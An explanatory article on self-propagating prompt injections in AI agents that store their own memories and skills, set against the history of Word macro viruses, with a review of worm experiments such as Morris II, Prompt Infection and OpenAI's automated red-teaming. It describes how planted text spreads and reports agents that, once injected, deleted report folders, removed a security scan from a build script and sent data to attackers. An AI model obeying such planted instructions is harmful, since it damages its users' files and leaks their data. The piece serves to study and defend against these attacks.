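# Self-propagating instructions in AI agents that write their own procedures

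## How agents store instructions and load them again

A self-propagating instruction is text that leads an AI agent to pass the same text on, either to its own later sessions or to other agents. It is somewhat like a computer virus, and more like the Word macro viruses of the 1990s, which spread inside ordinary documents, but it can be a sentence of plain English with no program code. Such a sentence can spread because some agents now keep files of notes, rules and procedures, write much of that material themselves, and follow it in later sessions.

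An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to decide what actions to take. The software around the model provides tools for opening files, running commands, browsing the web and sending messages. It gives the model a block of text, called the context, and the model responds with more text. If the response requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model works only from the context and what it learned in training.

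### Why agents keep files

An agent's context lasts for only one session, and ordinary use does not change the model, so the agent starts the next session without what it learned in the last one. An agent that spent Monday afternoon working out how to put a company's website online would have to work it out again on Tuesday. To avoid this, the agent writes what it learned to a text file, and the software copies that file into a later context. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a university research group that runs several such agents, a set of text files is enough to give a model a lasting identity and memory.

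Two open-source systems, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, show how this works in practice. OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine and communicates with people through messaging apps. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports over 40,000 active instances in April 2026, based on the project's own telemetry. Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, saves reusable procedures and loads them into future sessions. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* lists this as the system's first distinguishing feature.

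### Which files an agent reads, and when

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) defines a persistent carrier as any stored item whose content survives from one turn or session to another and can later enter the model's context again. The paper sorts carriers by several properties. The two that matter most here are who can write to the carrier and what causes the agent to read it.

| Carrier | Who may write it | When the agent reads it |
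|---|---|---|
| Startup file (rules, persona, user profile) | The owner, and the agent through its ordinary file tools | At the start of every session |
| Memory note | Mostly the agent, often without a request | Hermes Agent: at the start of every session. OpenClaw: long-term notes in private sessions only |
| Skill (a saved procedure) | The owner, the agent, or a stranger who publishes it | Name and description early on, full text when a task calls for it |
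| Scheduled task file | The owner, or the agent when someone asks it to | At a fixed interval |
| Shared document | Anyone with access | When a task leads the agent to open it |

OpenClaw's startup files sit in a folder called the workspace, where the agent's file tools also operate by default. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* describes them as files for the user to edit, but an agent with file tools can edit them too. *Agent workspace* warns that the agent's tools can also reach files elsewhere on the computer unless the owner turns on sandboxing, which isolates the agent's file changes and commands from the real machine.

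Zhang and colleagues describe an implicit order of trust among these files. Startup files rank highest, because the model treats their text as authoritative, followed by skills and then memory notes. The version they studied, from March 2026, did not enforce this order. A skill could direct the agent to change a startup file, and the software did not check where a file's contents had come from. They also write that all of these files enter the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. That is too strong for skills, at least in later versions. OpenClaw's *Skills*, from July 2026, states that only a compact list of skills goes there.

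Agents write most freely in their memory notes. Hermes Agent keeps two small files, one of about 2,200 characters for its own notes and one of about 1,375 for facts about the user. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* sets out the rules. The agent saves preferences, conventions and lessons without waiting for a request. The software scans each entry and blocks any that show signs of attack, but it asks for the owner's approval only if the owner has turned that option on. It writes a new entry to disk at once but loads it into the context only when the next session begins. OpenClaw's default instructions similarly allow an agent to review and update its long-term memory file without asking.

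A skill is usually a text file, sometimes with scripts attached, that describes how to carry out one kind of task. In Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent sees a list of names and descriptions and opens the full text only when it needs it. This keeps the context short, but an instruction inside a skill can go unread for a long time. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw follow the same open format for skills, and both can install them from ClawHub, a public marketplace that began as OpenClaw's. OpenClaw advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in June 2026 that it had found five malicious skills on ClawHub that the marketplace's scanning had not blocked.

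Scheduled task files let an agent run without anyone starting a conversation. In May 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the software by default ran the agent every 30 minutes (every hour for some account types) and told it to read a checklist and "follow it strictly". By late November, OpenClaw had dropped the checklist from its list of standard workspace files but kept scheduled turns. Hermes Agent has two kinds of scheduled run. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a heartbeat continues an existing conversation with its full history, while a job from the ordinary scheduler starts a new session each time.

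Unlike the other places where instructions are stored, shared documents have no rule that makes the agent load them. They matter because other people and their agents write in them. The distinction is not always clear, since a team can also keep its skills in a shared folder, where Hermes Agent will edit them in place if it has write permission. Nous Research tells users not to run two agents from one home directory, because each would load what the other wrote and they would build up "state neither of them (nor you) authored". The warning does not assume an attacker, since two agents that share a memory can pass text back and forth through routine note-taking alone.

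### How agents came to write their own procedures

An early and influential example is Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager used the language model GPT-4 to write a short program for each task, such as making a tool. A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the task had succeeded. If it had, Voyager stored the program in a library with a description. When a similar task came up, Voyager searched the library and put the closest matches into GPT-4's context. This let it build harder procedures out of easier ones without retraining the model. Its input was the state of the game rather than web pages or messages from strangers.

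Current products apply the idea to office work, programming and correspondence, where agents often read text written by strangers. OpenClaw's feature for this is called Skill Workshop. An early edition of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* labelled the feature experimental and left it off by default. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop plugin* still came with "pending review", and in July the agent still drafted a proposal and waited for its owner to approve it. By October the default had reversed. An unofficial guide, also titled *Skill Workshop*, records that in version 2026.10.4 the agent edited its own skills without asking and kept no copy of the earlier version. The next release saved the previous version before each change and added an undo function, but removed the approval step. By late November an optional approval step had returned, according to OpenClaw's current *Skill Workshop*,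 but by default changes still apply immediately and the owner can undo them afterwards.

An undo button helps owners only if they notice the change. OpenClaw shows a notice in its control panel, but notices in messaging apps are off by default, so someone who talks to the agent only through WhatsApp would not see one.

The agent can save a procedure in the middle of a task, or a background review can do it later. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, a review becomes due after the model has run ten times in a session, and it normally starts after 30 seconds of inactivity. The review works from a copy of the conversation and may make at most one change. It is supposed to save only what will help with a task the user is likely to repeat: a correction to the agent's method, a technique that worked after trial and error, or a repair to a faulty skill. Conversations started by the scheduler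 do not count, and the same applies to those of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a job. During the review, the software disables every tool except the one that edits skills.

These limits are sensible, and OpenClaw's developers expect most reviews to change nothing, but the software enforces only some of the limits. The model decides which lessons to keep, and the conversation it reviews may include web pages and documents the agent read. Hermes Agent runs a similar review after a turn, which may save a memory or update a skill. It also has a housekeeping routine that by default goes through the agent's own skills every seven days. According to Nous Research, this routine can archive a skill but never deletes one.

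Outside text can also enter skills legitimately, because both products have a command that lets a user have the agent write a skill from a web page or a folder of documents. Hermes Agent's version is meant to distil the source rather than copy its wording. That would tend to break an instruction that depends on exact phrasing, but could well preserve one that still works when paraphrased.

### Why a model follows text that its owner did not write

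Prompt injection occurs when an AI system reads some material and wrongly treats text in it as an instruction. For example, someone asks an agent to summarise a web page, the page contains an instruction addressed to AI agents, and the agent follows it.

The difficulty arises because a language model receives the owner's rules, the user's request, the web page and a stranger's chat message as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Zhang and colleagues point out that every token influences what the model produces next, regardless of where it came from. Developers label the parts of the sequence and train models to give the owner's part more weight. This helps, but the model learned that weighting from examples and applies it imperfectly, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat a web page only as information.

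A strict rule against following other people's text would keep an agent from doing much ordinary work, which involves following documents such as a setup guide, a colleague's checklist or the notes on a tax form. The model therefore has to judge which instructions its owner would want it to follow, based on the circumstances and on wording that an attacker can choose.

Storage makes it harder for the model to judge whether to trust a text. While a web page is in the context, a label at least marks it as a web page. If the agent saves a sentence from the page to its memory and the software does not record where it came from, the sentence appears among the agent's own notes in the next session, and the model has no good reason to doubt it.

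### From one reading to many

Zha and Wang describe the spread of an instruction as a repeating cycle of four steps. In *exposure*, the agent reads the text. In *storage*, it writes the text, or something equivalent, into a persistent carrier. In *reloading*, a later session reads that carrier. In *transmission*, the agent sends the text somewhere another agent will read it, and the cycle starts again when that agent does.

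They also give the dangerous pattern a compact form. In slightly simplified notation it is

W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃)

where W is a write of attacker-influenced text to a carrier f, R is a later reading of f that puts the text in front of the model, A is an action that could do harm, and ≺ means "comes before". The order is the point. A file is not dangerous just because an agent can write to it, nor just because an agent can read it; the danger arises when outside text goes in and later comes back to a model that still has the power to act on it. Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing, the reverse of the usual assumption about protecting a system from tampering. That is a useful correction, though their own formula needs both, and a defence that reliably blocked either one would break the chain.

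Discussions of the subject often run together three outcomes that call for different evidence.

An instruction persists in one agent when it stays in a file and the agent reads it again later. One line in a memory note is enough, even if it is never copied anywhere else.

An instruction spreads across one agent's sessions when it reaches sessions that would not have read the text that first carried it. For example, OpenClaw's long-term memory file loads only in private sessions. If the agent copies a line from that file into its general operating rules, group conversations will also load that line when they start.

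An instruction spreads between agents when a different agent, with its own files, adopts it. Each such transfer is a hop. An agent counts as infected for this purpose if it has stored the instruction and is disposed to pass it on, but studies test for this in different ways. Zhang and colleagues use a demanding standard, counting an agent as infected only if the text is in its core startup file, takes effect at each new session, and spreads to other agents without further help from the attacker. An experiment in which an agent obeys a planted sentence once shows prompt injection but none of these three outcomes.

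### A harmless instruction, followed through

Suppose somebody writes in a shared project document that every note should end with a fixed footer, and the footer repeats this request. Ana and Ben, who work on the project, each have an agent that keeps its own files.

Nothing happens unless a task requires Ana's agent to open the document. If the agent opens it, the model may treat the line as part of the content and at most mention it in a summary, or it may follow the instruction and put the footer on that day's note. In the second case the injection has worked, but it may still go no further, because the context disappears when the session ends.

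The request lasts only if the agent saves it to a file. Hermes Agent's guidance tells it to save project conventions, and a footer looks very like one. A scan for known attacks would probably not flag it. If Ana had turned on approval for memory writes, she would see the entry and could refuse it. OpenClaw's background review might skip it as a detail of one project. The save can also fail by accident. Nous Research warns that small models often say they have remembered something without saving anything. Or the agent may save only a shortened version, such as "project notes carry a footer", and lose the footer's exact text. This kind of change is called drift. The agent would still add a footer, but without the text that asks the next reader to do the same.

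A stored entry has no effect until a session loads it. A Hermes Agent conversation on a messaging app can run for weeks as a single session, and that session won't include the new entry. If the agent saved the footer as a skill, it loads the text only when a task matches the skill's description. OpenClaw archives any skill that the agent wrote and has not used or changed for 30 days. Ana might also notice the odd footer and delete the entry.

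Suppose none of this happens, and her agent now adds the footer to everything it writes. If the notes stay in her own folder, the instruction persists but doesn't spread. If they go into the shared folder, Ben's agent may read one. If the footer in that note no longer contains the request, the effect has spread without the instruction. When the request is still there, Ben's agent is in the position Ana's was in at the start, and it too may ignore the line, fail to save it, garble it or never load it again. The hop is complete only when Ben's agent has stored the instruction and will pass it on.

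An instruction must get through all four steps to complete the cycle, so its chance of doing so is the product of the chances at each step. With a hypothetical 80 per cent chance at each step, it would complete the cycle about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). An owner who refuses every unexplained memory entry reduces that to zero, whatever happens at the other steps. The 41 per cent applies to each agent the instruction can reach, so if ten agents work from the shared folder, about four of them would take up the footer and pass it on.

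## What Word macro viruses showed about documents that carry instructions

The footer in Ana's project notes has a precedent in Microsoft Word. Word documents can carry macros, small programs that automate tasks such as updating a stock list. In the 1990s, Word ran some macros automatically when a person opened the file, and people soon wrote macros that copied themselves from one document to the next. These macro viruses went through the same cycle of exposure, storage, reloading and transmission as an instruction that spreads among agents. Microsoft and the antivirus companies spent more than 25 years trying to stop them and the other macro malware that followed.

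### Concept and the global template

Antivirus specialists were discussing the idea of macro viruses in the 1980s, according to O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*, a book chapter on their history. Check Point Research's *The Death of Please Enable Macros and What It Means* reports that the researcher Joel McNamara wrote the first macro virus for documents in 1994 but kept it secret. Most people still thought that a computer could catch a virus only from a program. In July 1995, Concept began to infect Word documents. *Visual Basic Rises Again as a Document Malware Scripting Language* (Lemos, 2014) describes it as a proof of concept that copied itself into Word's default template.

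Word loads this file, the global template, whenever it starts, and every document uses it by default. Once Concept was in the template, it was present every time the person used Word. If it had stayed in the document it arrived in, it would have run only when someone opened that document, and deleting the document would have removed the virus.

The antivirus researcher Bontchev explains in *Macro Virus Identification Problems* that the Concept virus kept slightly different sets of macros in the document and in Word's template. One of the document's macros ran when somebody opened the file. In the template, another macro replaced Word's Save As command, so documents the person saved could pick up a copy of the virus. A colleague who opened one of those infected documents then had an infected template too.

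Bontchev defines a macro virus as a set of macros that can replicate recursively, meaning that its copies can also make copies. He calls a macro that can copy itself only once an "intended" virus, because its writer evidently meant to produce a real one. By the same test, an instruction that spreads from one agent to another is self-propagating only if the new copy can spread further.

### Melissa

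Concept depended on people to exchange files, but Melissa, which appeared on Friday 26 March 1999, sent the files itself. According to an advisory from CERT/CC (1999), the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, Melissa ran when a person opened an infected Word attachment with macros enabled. It then lowered Word's security settings, so that no warning would appear in future, and mailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it could read. It also infected Word's global template. Recipients saw a message from someone they knew, offering a document they had supposedly asked for.

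The virus sent 50 copies at a time, so it could spread even if most of them failed. If nine in ten recipients had deleted the message or refused the macros, each victim would still have infected about five more people, as long as their address books did not overlap much. The outbreak would have shrunk only if fewer than one in 50 recipients had let the virus run. Below that rate, the epidemiological reproduction number, which is the average number of new infections that one infection causes at the start of an outbreak, is less than 1.

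By Monday, Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers, according to an FAQ that CERT/CC (1999) published in May. The FAQ also cited first-hand reports from more than 300 organisations. One site received 32,000 copies within 45 minutes, and some sites took their mail systems offline. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Microsoft was among the companies affected and limited its e-mail.

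Most of the harm Melissa did was to disrupt mail service. It destroyed little, but CERT/CC warned that variants could do far worse. Melissa could also leak confidential papers, because once it had infected the Word template, the document it sent to 50 people might be one the victim had just written.

### Scanners and warnings

Antivirus companies used their existing signature scanners against macro viruses. These scanners search files for a sequence of bytes from a known virus, and they worked on viruses that the company had already analysed. The CAP virus, written by a 14-year-old in Venezuela, spread around the world within weeks. Bontchev writes that this was partly because most products could not remove it properly for some time.

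Cleaning an infected file could produce a new virus. Bontchev describes a computer that already had Concept and then caught a virus named Dzt, which overwrote one of Concept's macros. A scanner that could identify only Concept would detect enough of it to raise an alarm, then delete Concept's macros by name. That left behind one Dzt macro, which could replicate without the rest. Bontchev's remedy was to identify every fixed part of a virus before removing it. This prevented such accidents and nearly all false alarms, but a scanner that requires an exact match cannot recognise an uncatalogued variant. By 1998 there were more than 1,000 variants of macro viruses. CERT/CC similarly judged that filters for Melissa's subject line were very effective in the short term but useless once the wording changed.

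Some early protections failed because the companies that made them assumed that a macro virus needed macros that run automatically when a document opens or closes. Bontchev criticised this assumption in *Possible Macro Virus Attacks and How to Prevent Them*. Most of the viruses known at the time used such macros, so the products looked adequate until somebody used one of the many other ways to start a macro.

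Office 97 added a warning box that appeared when a document contained macros. The user could disable the macros, enable them, leave the document closed or ask for more information. Dormann (2016), in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, reviewed two decades of these messages for CERT/CC and judged this one to be clear about the danger, but the Melissa macro virus still spread.

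Some of Melissa's victims may never have seen a warning, though, so its spread doesn't cleanly test whether people heed warnings. Microsoft (1999) had disclosed two months earlier that Word 97 could run macros from a template without displaying the warning, and unpatched machines still had that flaw. Melissa also switched the warning off after its first run, so a user who had allowed it to run lost the chance to refuse the next macro virus.

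People also tried to protect the template itself. CERT/CC said that making the file read-only was a stop-gap at best, since a virus could get around this on several systems, and recommended that Word ask the user before changing the template. Microsoft later blocked the standard way for macros to copy themselves from the template into documents, but according to Bontchev, virus writers got around that too.

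### Signed macros and silence

Office 2000 introduced digital signatures for macros, which let a user or company mark particular authors as trusted. It also introduced three security levels. Word ran every macro on Low, asked the user before running macros on Medium, and ran only macros from trusted signers on High, ignoring all others without a message.

*The real reason for the decline of the macro virus* (Bontchev, 2006) credits the High setting with turning macro malware from "a major threat into a minor annoyance". Bontchev argues that nobody was tempted to run the macros because Office did not mention them. If Office had asked, he believes, most people would have clicked OK without thinking. Users hardly noticed the loss of macros, since they often sent each other documents but very rarely sent macros. A program could turn the setting off, as Melissa had done with earlier protections,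 but a macro would first have to run to do so.

Bontchev supports this by comparing macro viruses with e-mail worms that arrived as ordinary programs. Those worms were still common in 2006, and they too needed a person to double-click an attachment. If people had grown more careful, both kinds of attack should have declined, but only macro viruses did. Office silently ignored macros, while nothing comparable stopped programs. This is good evidence against user education as the explanation. It is weaker evidence that the Office setting was responsible, because virus writers may have turned to programs for other reasons, and Bontchev was one of the experts who had proposed the setting.

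It is unclear when Office made the setting its default. Bontchev writes that it was off by default in Office 2000 and on in later versions. Dormann's pictures show Office 2000 opening a document with macros disabled and offering no way to enable them, perhaps because that copy was set to High. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft credited the decline to a different default, which disables macros but notifies the user.

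The dates fit Bontchev's account better than Microsoft's. *VBA is not dead!* (Szappanos, 2014) links Office 2007 to the default that disables macros and shows a warning, and by then macro viruses had been declining for years. They peaked in April 2000, about a year before Office 2000's successor came out, so something other than the new default must have started the decline.

Restrictions on mail had less effect. Microsoft made it harder for a macro to send many messages through Outlook, but Bontchev lists this among the measures that virus writers circumvented or that failed to protect users. He also doubted that companies would ever let their mail servers discard Word attachments, because staff sent them to each other all day. CERT/CC's observations about Apple computers suggest that a tighter restriction might have slowed a virus without stopping it. Melissa could infect documents on a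 Mac but could not send mail from one, so it spread more slowly, and only when people shared files.

### Why macro malware came back

By about 2009 macro malware was practically extinct. Virus Bulletin's *Macro malware on the rise again* (2014) recounts a researcher's complaint that younger colleagues no longer knew how to analyse it. Macro malware returned in 2014, but the new macros downloaded other malicious software instead of copying themselves, and criminals mailed out documents containing them in bulk.

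Office still disabled macros by default, so the criminals designed documents that persuaded people to enable them. Szappanos examined 74 such documents. One showed a blurred transaction report with instructions for making it legible and an arrow to the place to click. Others claimed that the contents were confidential, and a few gave no explanation and relied on curiosity. The Register (2015) reported in April that Microsoft had counted about 501,000 affected machines. A year later, Microsoft found macros in 98 per cent of the Office-targeted threats that its mail protection service detected. That figure covers attempts rather than successful infections.

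Office's designers had made the criminals' work easier. Office 2007 displayed an explanation of the risk on the same screen where users could enable macros, and the option to block them was preselected. Office 2010 replaced this with a bar that had one obvious button, "Enable Content". Users could still see the explanation by clicking the message text, but Dormann discovered this only as he was finishing his review. He called the new design a step backwards and suspected that few people would ever see the explanation.

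When macro malware returned, it did not cause epidemics like those of the 1990s, perhaps because too few people enabled macros to sustain the spread. Suppose one person in ten clicks the button to enable macros. If each victim shares the document with four colleagues, one infection leads to 0.4 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. But a criminal who mails out a million copies infects 100,000 machines at the same click rate, even if no victim passes the document on. A warning can therefore stop spread from person to person and still fail badly against someone who sends the document to everyone directly.

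### The 2022 block

In 2016 Microsoft gave administrators an option to block macros in files from the internet. In February 2022 it announced that Office would block these macros by default. Microsoft, quoted in SC Media, said it made the change because its notification bar still let people enable macros with a click.

The block relies on a label known as the Mark of the Web, which Windows attaches to files from untrusted places such as websites and e-mail. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office runs the macros in a marked file if the file is in a trusted folder, a trusted publisher signed them, the organisation's policy allows them, or the user had already enabled them in that file. Otherwise it blocks them and shows a banner with no button to override the decision. The user can still remove the mark through the file's properties, but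 this is slower and harder to do by reflex.

The change reached users of a preview version in April 2022. In early July some of them noticed that it had stopped working, and Microsoft then confirmed that it had temporarily withdrawn the change in response to user feedback. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Reverses Office Macro Blocking Decision* (2022) quotes a complaint from someone who had written an Excel macro so that co-workers could update a stock document and found that the new banner offered no way to enable it. Microsoft resumed the rollout on 27 July and extended it to business customers on the slowest update schedule in January 2023.

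Attackers began to move away from macros before most users had the protection. The security company Proofpoint saw almost 700 e-mail attack campaigns that used the main type of Office macro in 2021, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that the use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. That period ended before the general rollout, so the announcements, including one about an older type of Excel macro, probably account for much of the fall. IBM later measured 93 per cent less spam carrying documents with these macros in 2023 than in 2022.

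Both companies counted attacks in the mail they monitor, not infected computers. The block greatly reduced one method of attack, but attackers continued to use others. In the months when Proofpoint saw macros decline, campaigns that used container files (archives and disk images) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175 per cent. Some containers also let attackers evade the block, which relied on the Mark of the Web, because the document inside did not carry that label even though the container did.

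### From Word to agents

Most parts of the Word story have a counterpart in agents that keep their own files.

| In Word | In an agent | What happened in Word |
|---|---|---|
| Global template | Startup file | One opened document affected every later session |
| Document | Shared file | Work depended on exchanging documents, so companies would not block them |
| Outlook address book | Messaging tools and contacts | Automatic sending turned a slow spread into a three-day outbreak |
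| Signature scanner | Scanner for skills and memory notes | It caught known viruses and missed new variants |
| Warning box | Approval prompt | Many people clicked through, and Melissa turned the warning off |
| Trusted signature | Approved publisher or reviewer | It worked well while people rarely exchanged macros |
| Mark of the Web | Taint label recording an untrusted source | It worked if the label stayed with the content |

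Word's global template and an agent's startup file match most closely. Each loads automatically and applies to all later work, and the software that reads it can also change it. Experience with the template suggests that file permissions alone are a weak defence if the program that follows the file can also change those permissions.

The warning box resembles the approval prompt less closely. A Word user had to decide whether to allow a program they could not read, whereas an agent's owner can read a proposed memory note in plain English. That should help, though owners who get dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. The default matters in both cases. When OpenClaw applies an agent's changes to its own skills immediately and lets the owner undo them later, it offers less protection at the moment of the change than Office 97 did.

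Melissa also lowered Word's security settings. An agent that can edit its own configuration could likewise follow an instruction to turn off the confirmation prompt that would have stopped the next change. To prevent this, developers would have to keep the setting for that prompt where the agent's tools cannot reach it.

### Where the comparison fails

A macro is a program, and Word runs it the same way every time. A language model, by contrast, may flag a planted instruction as suspicious, refuse to follow it or lose part of it, and may respond differently to the same text on two occasions. This helps the defender, because a refusal or a gradual change in the instruction can stop it from spreading at any step.

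Macro viruses did not always copy themselves perfectly. Bontchev describes a family named Rapi that lost some of its macros to a bug when a user saved a document normally. The reduced version soon lost several more, but the resulting third version copied itself reliably. Other viruses survived damage because they contained the copying code in several places. Imperfect copying therefore does not necessarily end an outbreak. Word reproduced Rapi's third version exactly, but a model can reword an instruction each time it passes it on, and the wording may never stabilize.

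Rewording also makes detection by a scanner harder. Bontchev's exact identification depended on comparing every fixed part of a virus with a stored record, but a sentence can be reworded without changing its meaning, which leaves no fixed part to compare.

The most successful defences in Word depended on separating a document's text from its macros. Word can display the text and ignore the macros, so a person can safely read a stranger's report. An agent's model has no equivalent way to read a page, because it receives information and instructions as one sequence of tokens. A 2026 demonstration with Word and Microsoft's Copilot assistant involved instructions written as ordinary text, which a block on macros does not affect.

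Software can still withhold tools from a model that has read untrusted text, or keep that text out of the model's files. But if agents silently ignored all outside instructions, as Office did with unsigned macros, their users would lose far more than Office users did. Hardly anyone needed a stranger's macros, but people install skills to get procedures that someone else wrote. Bontchev regretted that the policy would not work for ordinary programs, which people did download from dubious sources and send to each other. In this respect, skills are more like those programs than like macros.

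Finally, Melissa needed a person to open each attachment, so CERT/CC did not classify it as a worm, a program that spreads without human help. It could spread no faster than people opened attachments, and most of the refusals came from people who chose not to open them. An agent that checks its messages on a schedule can read a planted instruction while its owner is asleep. When agents read each other's messages unattended, most of this delay disappears, and only the model or the software around it can refuse the instruction.

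## Experiments with messages and documents passed between assistants

Since 2024, researchers have planted instructions in e-mails, messages and files that AI assistants read, and measured how often the assistants pass them on. The results depend heavily on whether the software or the model does the copying. If the software stores or forwards every text automatically, an instruction can travel some of the way without the model's help, but when the model writes each copy itself, the instruction can be lost at any copy.

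### Morris II, a worm for e-mail assistants

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) presented a worm named Morris II, after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. They tested it on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA, according to Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*.

The attacked e-mail assistants used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software keeps past e-mails in a database, searches it when the user wants a reply written, and puts the closest matches into the model's context. According to Nassi, quoted in Schneier (2024), the attacker's e-mail goes into the victim's database like any other. When a search later retrieves it, its text leads the model to put private details from other e-mails into the reply. The reply also repeats the planted text, which infects the recipient's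 assistant once that assistant's software stores the reply.

The software and the model each did part of the copying. The software stored every e-mail automatically, so the attacker did not need the model to save the message, and the model wrote the copy that went out. The attacker still depended on the search, because an e-mail that no query retrieved stayed in the database and had no effect. In an agent like Hermes Agent, the model decides what to save in its memory notes, which gives the defender one more chance to stop the copying.

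A later version of the paper, published in 2025, adds a filter named Virtual Donkey. It caught every copy of the worm in the researchers' tests and raised a false alarm on 1.5 per cent of harmless material. Worms are rarer than that, so most of the filter's alarms would be false. If one e-mail in 10,000 carried the worm, the filter would raise about 150 false alarms for each worm it caught.

### Prompt Infection, an instruction passed down a line of agents

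*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024) tested agents that work on one task in sequence. One agent read an e-mail, a PDF or a web page and passed its output to others with jobs such as summarising or editing. All the agents ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Text planted in the source directed each agent to drop its job, do what the attacker wanted and repeat the text for the next agent. The software delivered each agent's output to the next one automatically, but the model had to reproduce the planted text for it to spread.

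Lee and Tiwari tested whether the self-copying mattered by comparing this attack with a simpler one, which gave the first agent a command to relay but no instruction to keep relaying it. They tried both on 360 combinations of user request and attack, covering scams, malicious links and manipulated content. When every agent could see the whole message history, the self-copying attack did about 14 per cent better than the simpler one against GPT-4o, and about three times as well against GPT-3.5.

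The self-copying attack had a clearer advantage when each agent saw only part of the history, because the simpler attack rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying attack's own success rate fell by about 20 per cent, since a single agent that failed to repeat the text now stopped it from spreading. Assistants that belong to different people are in much the same position, because they see only what someone passes to them.

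To steal data, the attacker needed one agent to read the document, another to fetch private records and a third to send them out. With more than three agents in the line, the simpler attack, which did not copy itself, did about 8 per cent better at this on average, probably because having to repeat a long text gave each agent another chance to make a mistake.

The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model. Among the self-copying attacks that failed, GPT-4o had ignored the planted text in 66 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9 per cent. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing, made an error or copied the text incompletely. Attacks on GPT-3.5 therefore failed more often because it was less capable, not because it was better at ignoring planted text, and that kind of protection disappears as models improve.

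Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs and kept private memories. They infected one agent in each town at the start by overriding its system instructions. The infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town in about 5 turns and all 50 in the largest in about 11.

This rapid spread depended on a weakness in how the agents retrieved memories. The software retrieved only three at a time and favoured those that a model had rated as important. The attack included a passage that led the model to give it the top rating. Without that passage, GPT-4o rated the text at about 2 out of 10, the software retrieved other memories instead, and the infection died out after three turns.

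### Telling a model where a message came from

Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called LLM Tagging. The software puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next model can tell the message apart from a user's request. Used alone, tagging reduced the attack's success rate by only 5 per cent. The tag resembles a taint label, but only the model reads it and no software enforces it.

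Tagging worked much better in combination with other measures. When agents also had a standing order never to modify the user's instructions, 3 per cent of attacks succeeded. When the software combined tagging with repeating the user's request before and after each agent's message, 16 per cent did. Tagging combined with a special symbol that marked text from other agents stopped every attack.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because the special symbol alone had also stopped every attack until the researchers adapted their attack to it, and then 76 per cent got through. They wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones can defeat such defences. They also don't report a false-alarm rate, which here would be the share of legitimate messages between agents that the next agent wrongly disregarded. That rate matters because agents that ignored all of each other's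 messages would avoid infection but couldn't work as a team.

### Copilot in Word

In July 2026, Håkon Måløy demonstrated the same cycle in an ordinary office product, Microsoft's Copilot, which can draft a Word document from other documents. Willison (2026) quotes Måløy's account in *AI Worming through Word*. An attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later gives to Copilot as source material. Copilot may mistake them for part of the user's request and change the draft accordingly. It may also copy the hidden instructions into the draft, which can then pass them on without the original document.

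Here the model itself copies the instructions as it writes the new document. Unlike Morris II, the attack needs no database or memory, and unlike the Concept virus, it doesn't need to infect Word's global template.

The instruction still spreads only when a person chooses an infected document as a source. People routinely choose last year's report or a colleague's proposal, and they have no reason to treat that as a security decision. Word's macro warning at least appeared at the moment of risk. How far such an instruction would spread in an office depends on how often Copilot both makes the change and copies the instruction, and on how often people reuse the documents it wrote.

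### What OpenAI's automated tester found

OpenAI has found similar behaviour in tests of its own models. The company uses an automated attacker to look for weaknesses so that it can fix them before wider deployment (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). On 25 September 2026, it disclosed that this attacker had found prompt injections that lead an agent to copy them (OpenAI, *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, 2026). The attacker found them on 27 June, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026).

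CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes the post as saying that OpenAI had made self-copying a goal for the attacker. Besides its ordinary aim, each injection had to get the model to repeat the injection somewhere that others could read it. The finding therefore shows that an automated search can produce such text when someone asks for it, but it isn't evidence that such text arises spontaneously.

In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an e-mail from a personal trainer and arrange a session. The e-mail contained a harmless rule about the language of the reply and a request to quote the original message in full. The assistant complied, so its reply carried both instructions to the next reader. Here the model itself quoted the message, but many e-mail programs do so automatically and would copy the instructions even if the model ignored the request.

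Other attacks did more damage within the simulation. One user asked for a spreadsheet, and a fake system warning in the data led the agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Another agent removed a security scan from the script that built a program. In the workplace chat system Slack, an agent running on GPT-5.5 followed a series of messages that led it step by step away from its task, until it sent what the attacker wanted and reposted the injection. The e-mail and file attacks worked on internal research models based on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

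These experiments all used simulated tools, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them. Cross also points out that each published example shows one agent reproducing the text, with no second agent that reads the copy and passes it on. The examples therefore show that a model will copy the text, but not that other agents would keep passing it on.

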